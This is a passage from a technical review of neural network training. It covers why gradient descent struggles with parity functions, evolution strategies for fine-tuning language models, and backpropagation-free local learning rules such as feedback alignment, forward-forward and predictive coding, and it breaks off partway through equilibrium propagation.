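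*On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (Abbe, Kamath and colleagues, 2021) shows that the limits of SGD depend on batch size and numerical precision. If the computer rounds each gradient to about the nearest 1/256, SGD with batches of fewer than 32 examples can train a specially built network to imitate any learning algorithm. At the same precision, with batches far larger than 256², or about 65,000, SGD can do no more than a statistical-query learner. The theory doesn't settle the cases in between.

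Results for specially built networks are weak evidence about ordinary ones, and recent work has strengthened the case that ordinary networks fail. In *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries*, Barzilai and Shamir (2026) call the formal link between statistical queries and SGD "tenuous", because the noise in real SGD comes from the data and isn't adversarial. They analyze unmodified SGD directly instead. For periodic functions, which extend parity to continuous inputs, they prove that standard SGD on two-layer networks needs more examples than any fixed power of the number of inputs. The useful signal is so weak that the weights move almost at random and never line up with the direction that matters.

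Kearns's theorem implies that every statistical-query learner fails on some parity, but it leaves open whether a particular parity, such as that of all the bits, is hard. Shoshani and Shamir (2025) proved in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* that a network with one hidden layer, trained by slightly noisy gradient descent, fails on any fixed parity above a minimal size. However, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that a suitable recurrent network, which reads the bits one at a time, can learn the parity of the whole string.

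### Parities that ordinary networks learn

Ordinary networks can learn parity when only a few positions matter. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained many types of network on strings of up to 30 bits, in which two to four bits mattered. Each type had at least one step size at which it learned the rule perfectly in at least a fifth of its runs. In those successful runs, accuracy usually stayed at chance for a long time and then jumped suddenly.

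Barak and colleagues found good evidence that this pattern isn't blind luck, despite appearances. Random search would sometimes succeed almost immediately, but none of their million training runs did. Their analysis shows that the gradient slightly favors the relevant positions from the start, and that this advantage builds up long before accuracy improves.

When the parity depended on k of the n positions, the number of training steps grew roughly as n raised to a multiple of k, which is close to the best any statistical-query method can do. With 50 bits, there are 19,600 subsets of size three and about 1.3 × 10¹⁴ of size 25. So these experiments do not contradict the theorems, and learning a parity over half the positions remains infeasible.

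The difficulty also depends on the inputs being perfectly random. Suppose three positions matter and each bit is 1 only a tenth of the time. The parity is then odd in 82% of the strings where a given relevant bit is 1, but in only 24% of those where a given irrelevant bit is 1. A learner can easily detect that difference and use it to find the relevant positions one by one. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) credits Daniely and Malach with showing in 2020 that networks trained by gradient descent can learn parities from some uneven inputs.

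It also describes the "staircase" property, which Emmanuel Abbe and others identified. Rules with this property have simple parts that give a signal by themselves and make the next part easier to find, so gradient descent does well on them. Parity on random bits has no such parts, but natural tasks probably have many. For example, a model can predict text a little better by learning common words, and better still by learning grammar. Furman and colleagues still consider it an open question which property of practical tasks makes them learnable.

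### Training on intermediate steps

In 2017, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trained a network to determine whether the number of upward-sloping lines in a set of pictures was even or odd. When they trained it on the final answer alone, learning became much slower as they added pictures, and with enough pictures it made no progress. Their remedy was to train the network to classify each picture as well, and it then learned the task far faster.

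Kim and Suzuki proved a similar result for transformers, the networks behind most language models. Their model combines the relevant bits in pairs, then repeats this with the results until one value is left. If the training data include the correct intermediate values, a one-layer transformer can learn the whole procedure in a single gradient update. Each step is a parity of only two earlier values, and 50 bits form only 1,225 pairs. If the model has to generate the intermediate values itself, it can still learn in a few updates, given extra data for checking them.

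However, the worked steps reveal which positions matter, so this learner is given much of what Gaussian elimination has to find. The proof shows that gradient descent can learn a procedure that someone can already demonstrate, which is much easier than finding a hidden subset from the answers alone.

But demonstrations do not have to be common. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2025) trained transformers on the parity of all 50 bits in a string. A quarter of the training sequences included the running parity after each bit, and the rest gave only the answer. After about ten million sequences, the models' most likely response was still a short guess, right half the time. Reinforcement learning then rewarded correct answers. Long responses were right far more often than short ones, so they became more common, and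 accuracy quickly rose to 100%. The paper also proves that, in a simplified setting, the same two-stage training succeeds as long as demonstrations are not exponentially rare.

This doesn't always work. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) describes a chain of parities that a model failed to learn through supervised training followed by standard reinforcement learning. A method that showed the model part of the solution during training succeeded.

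Models trained to write out the steps can depend on them completely. In *Ceiling of a Task* (2026), transformers that wrote out the steps computed parity perfectly at every length from 8 to 256 bits, but their accuracy fell to chance when the experimenters erased those steps. Models trained only on final answers reached 66% accuracy at 8 bits and 50% at greater lengths. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) proves that training in stages can teach a transformer to do the steps internally instead of writing them out, even when the number of relevant bits grows in proportion to the length of the string.

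### Whether general AI has to learn parity from examples

People can't learn parities from examples by intuition either. Nobody can look at 200 random strings of 100 bits and see which ten positions matter. Someone who knows some algebra would recognize the type of problem and run a program to solve it, so the fair test of an AI system is whether it can do the same.

Singhal, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs*, ran almost exactly this test. They chose ten positions out of 100 and supplied 200 labeled strings, half of them for checking candidate answers. A language model could propose up to five programs, and the experimenters kept the one that did best on the strings reserved for checking. These were the results on new strings:

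| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Networks of 1 to 2 billion weights, trained from scratch | 50–51% |
| Pretrained networks of that size, fine-tuned on the examples | 50–51% |
| Genetic algorithm | 54% |
| GPT-5 writing programs, without tools | 50% |
| GPT-5 writing programs, with tools | 100% |

Direct training still failed with more data. A smaller network trained on 100,000 examples fitted all of them but scored 51% on new strings. GPT-5 needed its tools, probably because finding the subset takes more calculation than it can do reliably in text. Its weights did not change during the test. Gradient descent had already produced a model that could choose and use a suitable method, and the theorems about learning parity directly don't limit what such a model can do.

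A skeptic could reply that GPT-5 had read about Gaussian elimination, and that a general AI should be able to invent such methods. This is a better objection, but the parity theorems don't show that a trained model can't invent methods.

Evolution gives another reason to doubt the objection. The computer scientist Leslie Valiant modeled biological evolution as a form of learning, and *Evolution and Computational Learning Theory* (2013) explains the model in terms of statistical queries, which cannot learn parities efficiently. Yet evolution produced people, who devised Gaussian elimination. Valiant's model greatly simplifies evolution, and human inventors also drew on their culture and on what they had learned in their own lifetimes. But if the model is roughly right, a process with the same limitation has already led to general intelligence.

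Gradient descent would still be at a disadvantage on a rule that gives no partial credit, comes with no worked steps and can be solved only by a method no one has found yet. It is hard to name a rule like this that people do learn. Singhal and colleagues included one task whose labels were computed from SHA-256, a cryptographic function designed to give random-looking results. No method they tried, including program writing with tools, scored above 54%.

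## Evolution strategies: training by random changes to the weights

Evolution strategies train a network with forward passes alone, without backpropagation. They do no better than gradient descent on parity, but they can work with scores that have no slope. Until 2025, researchers had mostly used them on networks of a few million weights or fewer. Since then, several groups have used them to fine-tune language models with billions of weights, which means training a pretrained model further on a particular kind of task.

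Ingo Rechenberg's original version, from 1965, compared a solution with one altered copy and kept the better of the two. The modern version keeps none of its copies:

1. Start from the current weights, μ, a list of d numbers.
2. Draw a list v of d random numbers from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Multiply it by a small number σ and add it to the weights to make an altered copy.
3. Run the copy on some tasks and record its score, f(μ + σv). Higher is better.
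4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with fresh random numbers until there are N scores.
5. Multiply each v by the score of its copy, average the results, and add a small multiple of that average to μ. Throw the copies away and go back to step 2.

In the earlier example, a single weight w starts at 0 with a loss of (w − 3)², and the slope there is −6. Copies at 0.1 and −0.1 have losses of 8.41 and 9.61. Dividing the difference of −1.2 by the distance of 0.2 gives −6 again, so two forward passes are enough to find the slope for one weight. But when a model has a billion weights, each random change alters all of them at once, and the score doesn't show which alterations helped.

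The procedure is easy to spread over many machines. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) store only the seed of the random number generator for each copy. Any machine can recreate the copy's random changes from the seed, so the machines mainly need to exchange scores. They also don't have to keep the intermediate values of the forward pass in memory, because there is no backward sweep.

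### Why the score needs no slope

The method improves the average score of the copies, J(μ) = E[f(μ + σv)], where E means the average over random lists v. If x is the weights of one copy, J(μ) is the integral of f(x)p(x) over all possible x, where p(x) is the probability density of drawing x, proportional to exp(−|x − μ|²/2σ²).

Moving μ doesn't change the score of any given x. It only changes how likely x is. The derivative of p(x) with respect to μ is p(x) times (x − μ)/σ², and since x − μ = σv, that equals p(x) times v/σ. So the gradient of the average score is

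∇J(μ) = (1/σ) E[v · f(μ + σv)]

Step 5 of the procedure estimates this average from N samples, with the factor 1/σ absorbed into the step size. The formula uses the value of f, not its derivative.

Suppose a one-weight model passes a test if its weight is above 0. It scores 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails, so the slope of the score is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it is undefined, and gradient descent can't improve the weight. But if the current weight μ is −σ, about 16% of the randomly changed copies pass, and that share rises smoothly as μ rises, so the average score of the copies has a usable slope.

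Reinforcement learning can also use pass-or-fail scores, but it normally needs a network that can be trained with backpropagation. Evolution strategies don't use backpropagation, so they can train a network whose weights are whole numbers, or one that calls ordinary software partway through a calculation.

### The price in forward passes

The cost is easiest to see when f is a straight slope with gradient g. Many implementations score each v twice, at μ + σv and μ − σv, and divide the difference by 2σ. On a straight slope this gives exactly v·g, so the estimate from one direction is v(v·g). Its average over all v is g, as it should be. But its average squared length is (d + 2)|g|², which leaves an average squared error of (d + 1)|g|². Averaging N independent directions divides this by N:

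squared error = (d + 1)/N × |g|²

With a billion weights and a million directions, the squared error is about 1,000 times the squared length of the gradient, so the error is about 32 times as long as the gradient. Reducing the error to the length of the gradient would take a billion directions and two billion forward passes. Backpropagation computes the exact gradient using about as much compute as a few forward passes.

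The gap widens as models grow. *Scaling Zero-Order Pretraining through Model Sharding* (Chaubard, Kochenderfer and Ré, 2026) points out that the number of directions must grow in proportion to the number of weights to keep the error constant, and that each forward pass also takes more computing in a larger model. A model ten times as large therefore needs about a hundred times as much computing per step, compared with about ten times as much with backpropagation.

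### Why thirty copies can be enough

Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned models of up to eight billion weights with only 30 copies per step. By this formula, the squared error for the largest models would be more than 200 million times the squared gradient, so the training should have failed. Their main task was Countdown, in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, for example 100 × (6 + 3) + 50 = 950. But the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B, an open Chinese model, rose from 31.2% to 66.8% on this task.

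The formula is correct, but the length of the error is a poor guide to whether a step helps. Nearly all of the error is at right angles to the gradient, and a sideways step on an even slope loses no height. In *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) split each update into an uphill part and a sideways part. In their analysis, the average uphill part is the same for any number of copies, while the sideways part is √(d/N) times as long, where d is the number of weights and N is the number of copies. For seven billion weights and 30 copies, the model moves about 15,000 units sideways for every unit uphill.

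Sideways movement does harm only where the score curves downwards. The expected loss from it is proportional to the total curvature over all directions, divided by the number of copies. If the score of a pretrained model is nearly flat in most directions, that total can be modest even with billions of weights. Once there are enough copies to make the loss negligible, adding more helps little. When Dailey and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-7B on small Sudoku puzzles, the improvement per step leveled off at around 30 copies.

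Partway through training in the same runs, all 30 copies scored worse than the current model in step after step, yet the model kept improving. Each random change was about eleven times as long as the step the model then took. The copies had overshot to where the score was lower in every direction, but those that scored least badly still showed which directions were better. Taking a normal-sized step toward only the best of the 30 also worked, though not as well as averaging. Smaller random changes produced more copies that beat the current model, but learning was slower because tiny changes to the weights alter the score haphazardly, and this noise hid the differences between good and bad directions.

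*Neural Thickets* (2026) offers another explanation of why random changes work on pretrained models. It argues that small changes to the weights of a large pretrained model often produce specialists at particular tasks, while small changes to a small model very rarely do. As evidence, it reports that a method with no training steps rivals standard fine-tuning. The method makes many randomly changed copies of the model, keeps the best few and lets them vote on each answer. But in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) matched or beat those gains on most reasoning tasks by keeping the selection and voting but adding random biases to the model's output scores instead of changing its weights. The gains therefore don't require specialists to be common among slightly changed models, and the flatness explanation has better support.

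Even 30 copies may be more than necessary. Cho and Han (2026), in *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*, improved capable models of 0.5 to 7 billion weights with two copies per step, using only right-or-wrong scores. They had to switch off the usual rescaling of the scores, because with two copies it turns any difference, however slight, into +1 and −1. Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, found rescaling essential in their larger populations. They also found that larger pretrained models need fewer copies, the opposite of what one would expect from the error formula alone. Pretraining by backpropagation seems to do the hard part of the learning and leave a model that tolerates a lot of random change to its weights.

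### EGGROLL: cheaper copies

Evolution strategies used to be slow on graphics chips because each input went through a different copy of the weights, and the chip had to load each copy from memory. When many inputs share the same weights, the chip loads them once and reuses them. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) calculated in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* that with separate copies, a chip does less than one arithmetic operation per byte moved, while a current Nvidia chip needs about 300 to stay busy.

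Their method, EGGROLL, gives the random changes a simple structure. In its simplest form, it generates two random lists, a and b, for a table of weights W and changes the entry in row i and column j by σaᵢbⱼ. For a table of 8,192 by 8,192 weights, that takes 16,384 random numbers instead of 67 million. For an input x, the altered layer computes Wx + σa(b·x). All the copies share the work of multiplying by W, and each adds only a small correction. With large populations and models of a billion weights, training became over a hundred times faster, reaching up to 91% of the speed at which the chip can run the model without training it.

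A single change of this type has rank one, so every row is a multiple of the same list of numbers. An average of many such changes doesn't have this restriction, so the weights can still move in any direction. In *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, Kaya and Hashemi (2026) calculated how much the simpler changes increase the squared error on a straight slope. For an m by n table of weights and changes of rank r, the factor mn + 1 in the squared error becomes mn + 1 + 2(m + n + 1)/r. For rank-one changes to a 4,096 by 4,096 table, the increase is 0.098%.

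So EGGROLL loses almost no information per copy, but it doesn't reduce the number of copies, since the term mn is still there. The hundredfold gain is relative to older evolution strategies, not backpropagation.

### What the average update converges to

Sarkar and colleagues also proved that, under mild conditions, the average update of ordinary evolution strategies converges to the gradient as models grow, provided that σ shrinks faster than 1/√d. A list of d random numbers has a length of about √d, so the copies are about σ√d away from the current weights. The condition makes this distance shrink to zero, and over a very short distance any smooth score changes almost linearly. The score may have jumps farther from the current weights. EGGROLL converges to the same gradient, even at rank one, but σ must shrink faster still. If σ shrinks too slowly, the update can grow without limit on some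 smooth functions.

The theorem describes the average over infinitely many copies, so it doesn't address sampling error. It probably doesn't describe current practice closely either. Dailey and colleagues used a σ of 0.001 on about seven billion weights, which puts the copies at a distance of about 84 from the current model. The theorem concerns a limit, so it sets no exact threshold for this distance, but when every copy scores worse than the current model, the score clearly isn't changing linearly with the weights.

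Kaya and Hashemi derived the average EGGROLL update at practical settings. It is the gradient of the blurred score after a filter has weakened its most rapidly varying components. A component that varies at rate s along one of the table's main directions shrinks by a factor of 1 + σ²s²/r. Because some components shrink more than others, the average update can point in a different direction from the unfiltered gradient, and it need not be the gradient of any function.

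Kaya and Hashemi constructed a case in which this matters, using a sum of cosines of four weights. At rank one, EGGROLL moves away from a peak of this function, while at rank two it moves towards it. The example depends on random changes large enough to reach places where the function has a different shape. On any quadratic function, the average update equals the gradient exactly, at every rank and every σ. They also designed corrections for the distortion, but in their tests on language models the corrections didn't improve results enough to justify the extra computing. A simpler change is to compare each copy with the average of the others instead of with its own mirror image, which takes one forward pass per direction rather than two. In 14 fine-tuning tests on models of up to 14 billion weights, this version significantly beat EGGROLL in 11, given equal time, and never did significantly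 worse.

### Pretraining from scratch

All the fine-tuned models had first learned language by backpropagation. To test pretraining, Sarkar and colleagues built a network that backpropagation could hardly train. It is recurrent, stores its weights as 8-bit whole numbers, and is non-linear only because it clips numbers that grow too large. Their size formula gives about 4.9 million weights. They trained it to predict text one character at a time, with populations from 2 to 1,048,576.

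Larger populations did better on the same data, and a population of two did far worse. With the largest population, evolution strategies reached a loss of 3.40 bits per byte, which is better than the 3.58 reached by a transformer with the same number of layers and the same width trained by backpropagation.

However, the baseline was weak. The transformer was trained with plain stochastic gradient descent, which works poorly on transformers, so developers normally use Adam or a newer optimizer. Each training step used only 16 sequences for both models, which favors a method that can extract more from the same text by adding copies. The largest population also took around 180 times as many GPU-hours as the baseline. A fair comparison would have given the transformer a good optimizer and the same computing budget, which could have been used to train a much larger transformer. The two networks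 also differ in design, so the result reflects both the training method and the architecture.

The experiment shows that evolution strategies can pretrain a network without usable gradients, and that more computing can partly make up for having less text. This substitution could matter if developers run short of text, but they would first compare evolution strategies with other ways of using 180 times as much computing on the same data.

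Later tests of training from scratch haven't gone much further. Chaubard and colleagues used about 80,000 GPU-hours on recurrent models with up to 8.44 million weights. With about 150 GPU-hours each, single models trained with random changes reached 2.9 to 3.0 bits per byte, and a reproduction of EGGROLL reached 3.2. These figures aren't comparable with the 3.40 because they used different text. Their own method did best, at 2.5. It splits the network into two experts, trains each on its own share of the text, and combines their predictions afterwards. A random change to one expert then adds no noise to the other's score, but the experts can't learn from each other's text.

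*EA4LLM* (2025) reports pretraining on a far larger scale, with the loss falling steadily for models of 0.5 to 32 billion weights at a population of 30. It also notes that the updates can be noisier than true gradients and are sensitive to the settings. The falling loss shows that the updates move the weights in a useful direction on average, but it is much weaker evidence that they could produce a competitive language model at an affordable price.

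### Fine-tuning compared with reinforcement learning

The usual alternative to evolution strategies in fine-tuning is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method. GRPO samples several answers to each question, compares their scores, and uses backpropagation to make the better answers more likely.

Sarkar and colleagues compared the two on Countdown, using a recurrent language model with 1.5 billion weights. Given the same hardware and time, EGGROLL reached 35% and GRPO 23%. One reason is that EGGROLL uses less memory, because it doesn't have to prepare for a backward sweep. The chip could therefore generate 1,024 answers at once with EGGROLL, against 64 with GRPO. Using a recurrent model helped, because a transformer's memory use grows with the length of its answers. On Qwen3-4B, a transformer, EGGROLL and reinforcement learning both raised the average score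 on five mathematics tests from 28.0% to 41.4%. The reinforcement learning figures in that comparison came from another group's published results.

Qiu and colleagues reported a much larger lead for evolution strategies. They won on all seven models tested on Countdown, with one group of settings for every model, while GRPO had a separate search for good settings each time. Then Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, ran the same code for evolution strategies against another implementation of GRPO. GRPO came out ahead in seven of eight comparisons, usually by a few points. Two models appear in both studies, and their Countdown accuracies suggest why the conclusions differ:

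| Model | Study | Evolution strategies | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qiu and colleagues | 37.3% | 14.8% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Abdi and colleagues | 53.0% | 56.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Qiu and colleagues | 16.8% | 14.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Abdi and colleagues | 15.2% | 37.6% |

On the Llama model, evolution strategies scored about the same in both studies, while GRPO's accuracy more than doubled between the earlier study and the later one. On the Qwen model, GRPO's accuracy rose almost fourfold. Abdi and colleagues mention differences in implementation, settings and evaluation as possible causes. Whatever the cause, much of the early lead for evolution strategies was probably due to GRPO's poor performance in the earlier study.

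### Forgetting

While training Qwen2.5-1.5B on Countdown, Abdi and colleagues also tested repeatedly whether it was losing existing abilities, using HellaSwag, a set of questions about how an everyday situation is likely to continue. Under GRPO its HellaSwag score stayed level, but under evolution strategies it fell by about 10% from its best value. Most of that decline came after Countdown accuracy had almost stopped rising, at about 200 steps.

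They blamed the sideways movement. After 500 steps, evolution strategies had moved the weights about 1,000 times as far as GRPO had. GRPO left about 95% of the weights practically unchanged, while evolution strategies changed nearly all of them. *Hyper-ES* (2026) attributes unstable training to the same kind of drift, and proposes searching a much smaller space, chosen to contain directions that matter for the task.

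Ba and colleagues dispute that the movement caused the forgetting. They found that a small share of the weight changes, the larger ones, accounts for all the improvement on the task, and that most of the rest has little effect. With suitable training settings, their models largely kept their other abilities despite moving a long way. They think that Abdi and colleagues' models overfitted a small training set, which had only 200 examples. This is plausible, since the original finding rests on one model, one new task and one test of old abilities. It also fits Dailey and colleagues' picture of a score that is flat in most directions. But a direction can be flat for Countdown and steep for something that nobody is testing, so large random movement remains a risk for a model with many uses. (Models trained by gradient descent also forget, and the remedies belong with continual learning.)

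### More varied answers

Two groups have separately found that evolution strategies have one advantage over GRPO when a model may try a problem many times. Researchers measure success over repeated attempts with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. Reinforcement learning tends to raise pass@1 by making the kinds of answer that already work more likely, and the model then stops using rarer approaches that would have solved other problems.

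*Beyond the Best Guess* (Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues, 2026) compared evolution strategies with reinforcement learning on mathematics, using models of 1.5 to 32 billion weights. On grade-school problems, evolution strategies usually caught up with reinforcement learning at two attempts per problem and did better with more. Given enough attempts, some of the original models outperformed their reinforcement-trained versions, but none outperformed the versions trained with evolution strategies. The studies by Hayes, Qiu, Dailey and their colleagues all came from Cognizant AI Lab, so the independent support from Ba and colleagues matters. They found that, with equal computing, GRPO produced larger average gains in pass@1, while evolution strategies did better at 16 and 32 attempts. After training on the easier problems, GRPO models did worse than the original model at both 16 and 32 attempts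 in 15 of 18 comparisons.

A likely reason is that evolution strategies favor weights that still do well after small changes, which discourages reliance on one finely tuned type of answer. The advantage is useful for open problems in mathematics, where a computer can check thousands of attempts and only one has to be right. Ba and colleagues got some of both benefits by running GRPO and evolution strategies one after the other, which suggests that developers could add evolution strategies as an extra stage without giving up backpropagation.

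### A different route to the gradient

In Dailey and colleagues' own model, the whole expected improvement comes from the part of the update that lies along the gradient, and the sideways part can only reduce it. This counts against their view that their results are a paradigm shift in optimization, with a mechanism different from that of gradient descent. The copies that are all worse than their parent also count against it, because they are surprising if evolution strategies work by finding better copies, but much less so if the method compares copies to estimate a slope.

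Evolution strategies therefore replace backpropagation but leave gradient descent mostly in place. The method follows the gradient of a blurred score, which may be why its answers are more varied, and EGGROLL's filter can make the step deviate from that gradient. These differences are small, and neither has been shown to enable a kind of learning that gradient descent lacks.

Evolution strategies would be a stronger candidate to replace gradient descent if the hardware changed. Chaubard and colleagues have in mind chips that can only run a network forwards, which would suit a method that needs no backward pass. On such chips, evolution strategies could be the most efficient option for some fine-tuning, but the compute needed for pretraining would still grow with the square of the model's size.

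## Local learning rules: training without backpropagation

A local learning rule changes each connection using only information available near it, such as the activity of the two units it joins. These rules interest researchers largely because the brain learns very well and doesn't seem to use backpropagation.

In 1989, Francis Crick described why backpropagation is hard to reconcile with the brain. Backpropagation sends errors backwards through the same weights that carried the signal forwards. A synapse, the connection between two neurons, carries signals only one way, and a separate return connection has no obvious way to copy its strength. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect*, a review by Al Mubasher and Awad (2026), lists further mismatches. Neurons communicate in brief spikes, which lack the well-defined slope that backpropagation needs. Backpropagation also has to store every layer's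 activity until the backward sweep arrives, and for sequences it has to work through the whole history in reverse.

Geoffrey Hinton, who helped popularize backpropagation in 1986, found such objections persuasive in 2017. "My view is throw it all away and start again," he told the news site Axios, in a story excerpted in Slashdot's *Artificial Intelligence Pioneer Says We Need To Start Over* (2017). Other scientists at the same conference thought backpropagation would keep a core role. According to TOPBOTS, Hinton also complained that people clearly don't need all the labeled data that networks were using. That complaint is weaker now, because language models use backpropagation to learn most of what they know from unlabeled text.

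By October 2023, Hinton had changed his mind. At a panel recorded by CBMM (2023), a research center at MIT, he said that digital models trained by backpropagation were "probably just a better form of intelligence" than the brain. For 50 years he had thought that making AI more like the brain would make it work better, but he no longer really believed it. The 2017 remark is therefore outdated even as Hinton's own opinion, though research on brain-like learning rules has continued.

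### Feedback alignment: errors sent back through random weights

Lin, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Nonlinear Direct Feedback Alignment for Scalable Backpropagation-Free Training*, give the rule by which backpropagation computes the errors of layer l from those of the layer after it. In slightly different notation, it is

δₗ = (Wₗ₊₁ᵀ δₗ₊₁) × φ′(aₗ)

Here δₗ is the list of error signals for the layer's units, Wₗ₊₁ᵀ is the next layer's table of weights used in reverse, and φ′(aₗ) is the slope of each unit's non-linear function at its current input. Each weight then changes in proportion to the error signal of the unit it feeds and the activity of the unit it comes from. Wₗ₊₁ᵀ is a problem for a brain because the backward route has to use the forward route's weights.

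Feedback alignment replaces Wᵀ with a fixed table of random numbers. The error signal it sends back can still be useful because the forward weights adapt to the random ones. For example, a network might have two weights in a row, both starting at 0, with an input of 1, a target of 5, a feedback number of −0.5 and a step size of 0.01. Its output is 0, so the slope of the squared error with respect to the output is −10.

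- In the first step, the first weight changes by −0.01 × (−10) × (−0.5) = −0.05. The second weight stays at 0, because the value reaching it is 0.
- In the next step, the value reaching the second weight is −0.05, so this weight changes by −0.01 × (−10) × (−0.05) = −0.005.

The second weight now has the same sign as the random number, so the feedback pushes the first weight in the right direction. The network then reaches the target with weights of about −1.7 and −2.9. In a larger network, the forward weights also partly align with the random ones, which gives the method its name. A variant called direct feedback alignment sends the output error straight to every layer through separate random tables, so all the layers can update at the same time.

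Plain feedback alignment works on small pictures but does badly on ImageNet, a standard set of 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 categories. Al Mubasher and Awad cite a 2018 test in which it reached about a quarter of backpropagation's accuracy on ImageNet. The gap almost disappears if the feedback weights can learn too. Weight Mirror, which adjusts them to match the forward weights, reached 76.6% accuracy with a standard 50-layer network, against 77.1% for backpropagation. Crick's objection about symmetric connections is therefore weaker than it looked in 1989, because connections that start out different can learn to match.

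Lin and colleagues attribute the remaining gap between direct feedback alignment and backpropagation to the fixed tables. The slopes of a non-linear network depend on its current activity, so the correct feedback differs from one input to the next, but a fixed table transforms errors the same way for every input. Their method attaches a small two-layer network to each hidden layer and trains it to predict the right answer from that layer's activity. The slopes of this small network serve as the feedback. On ImageNet, this raised the accuracy of a 32-layer network from 44.2% to 61.3%, compared with 69.2% for backpropagation. A small vision transformer, which had learned almost nothing with fixed tables, reached 66.3%, compared with 73.6% for backpropagation.

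The training behind these results was only partly local, because the ImageNet networks consisted of three blocks with ordinary backpropagation inside each one. Accuracy fell with more blocks. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, the 32-layer network scored 55.4% with four blocks and 50.5% with 16, compared with 68.0% for backpropagation through the whole network. Splitting the network could make the backward computation about four times as fast, with enough hardware to process all the blocks at once.

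### Forward-forward: every layer learns to tell real from false data

Hinton proposed the forward-forward algorithm in 2022, partly as a better account of learning in the brain's cortex and partly for hardware that uses less energy, as Synced (2022) reported. It replaces the backward sweep with another forward pass:

1. Show the network a real example, such as a picture of a seven with the label "7". Each layer adjusts its weights to raise its "goodness", which is the sum of the squares of its units' activities.
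2. Show it a false example, such as the same picture with the label "4". Each layer adjusts its weights to lower its goodness.

To classify a new picture, one can try every label and choose the one with the highest goodness. Wu, Liu and Chen (2026), in *The Price of Locality*, write each layer's loss as

−log S(G⁺ − θ) − log S(θ − G⁻)

where G⁺ and G⁻ are its goodness on a real and a false example, θ is a threshold, and S squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Suppose the threshold is 3 and a layer has two units with activities of 1 and 2. Its goodness is 5, so it gives the example a probability of S(2), or 88%, of being real.

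Forward-forward still trains each layer by gradient descent, but on that layer's own loss. No error passes between layers, so the method does not use the gradient of the network's overall loss.

On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, the accuracy of forward-forward methods has risen from about 59% in Hinton's first version to almost 92% in *Synthetic Benchmarks Overstate Forward-Forward Scaling* (Chen, 2026). Chen built a strong version of the method to find out how well it could perform. The same network trained by backpropagation still scored 2.4 points higher on CIFAR-10 and 5.9 points higher on CIFAR-100. On larger pictures from 100 ImageNet categories, the forward-forward network scored 49.4%, while a different network pretrained by backpropagation without labels had reached 75.6%.

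On artificial data, however, Chen's method overtook backpropagation as the number of categories grew, and led by two points at 50 categories. Tests on artificial data are evidently a poor guide to how the method performs on photographs. Forward-forward used more memory than backpropagation in this comparison, although the usual argument is that it needs less because it doesn't have to store every layer's activity. On a graphics card with 8 gigabytes of memory, forward-forward used 7.9, while backpropagation used 4.2 by processing each batch in pieces. Backpropagation was also slightly faster.

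Wu and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap. The first is that all the layers learn at once, so an update to one layer changes the inputs of the next, which has just adapted to the old ones. Backpropagation also updates all the layers at once, but every update is computed to reduce the same loss. The second is that in deep forward-forward networks, the responses to different inputs grow more alike from layer to layer, so the later layers have little information for telling the inputs apart.

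The proof about moving targets shows that the error quickly falls to within a certain distance of the best possible value. That distance is an upper bound, so the error could still fall further, and the proof applies only while the weights stay fairly close to their starting values. Wu and colleagues report an experiment in which the error fell quickly and then leveled off, as expected. Together with Chen's matched comparison, this makes it unlikely that better settings alone would close the gap.

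### Predictive coding: units settle to reduce local errors

Predictive coding began as a theory of the brain in which each level predicts the activity of another and some neurons signal what the prediction missed. In the version used for machine learning, each layer's activity hₖ has a prediction fₖ(hₖ₋₁) computed from the layer before it. Kerjan, Høier and Scellier (2026), in *Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation*, define the network's energy as half the sum of all the squared errors:

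E = ½ Σ ‖hₖ − fₖ(hₖ₋₁)‖²

A forward pass makes every prediction correct, so the energy is zero. The usual training method then holds the output at the target, which creates an error in the last layer. The hidden units shift their activities to reduce the energy, and this spreads the error back through the network. Once they have settled, each weight changes in proportion to the error of the unit it feeds and the activity of the unit it comes from.

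The small network from the explanation of backpropagation had an input of 1, weights of 2 and 3, an output of 6 and a target of 5. When the output is held at 5, the middle unit moves from 2 to 1.7, the value of h that minimizes ½(h − 2)² + ½(5 − 3h)². Its error is 1.7 − 2 = −0.3, and the error at the output is 5 − 3 × 1.7 = −0.1. The two weights therefore change in proportion to −0.3 × 1 = −0.3 and −0.1 × 1.7 = −0.17.

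Backpropagation gave slopes of 6 and 4, so it would also lower both weights, but in a ratio of 1.5 rather than about 1.8. Predictive coding provably gives the same gradients as backpropagation under special conditions. Al Mubasher and Awad note that one version that meets such conditions matched backpropagation on small pictures but took about 100 times as much computing.

### Equilibrium propagation: comparing two settled states

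In 2017, Benjamin Scellier and Yoshua Bengio published a method for any system that settles into a state of lowest energy, as the currents in some electrical circuits do. It has three steps:

1. Fix the inputs and let the system settle. This is the free state, h⁰, and its output is the system's answer.
2. Pull the output slightly towards the target and let the system settle again, into the nudged state, hᵝ.
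3. Change each weight according to the difference between the two states.

Let E be the energy, C the loss, and β the strength of the nudge. While the nudge is on, the system minimizes F = E + βC. For weights θ and step size η, the update is

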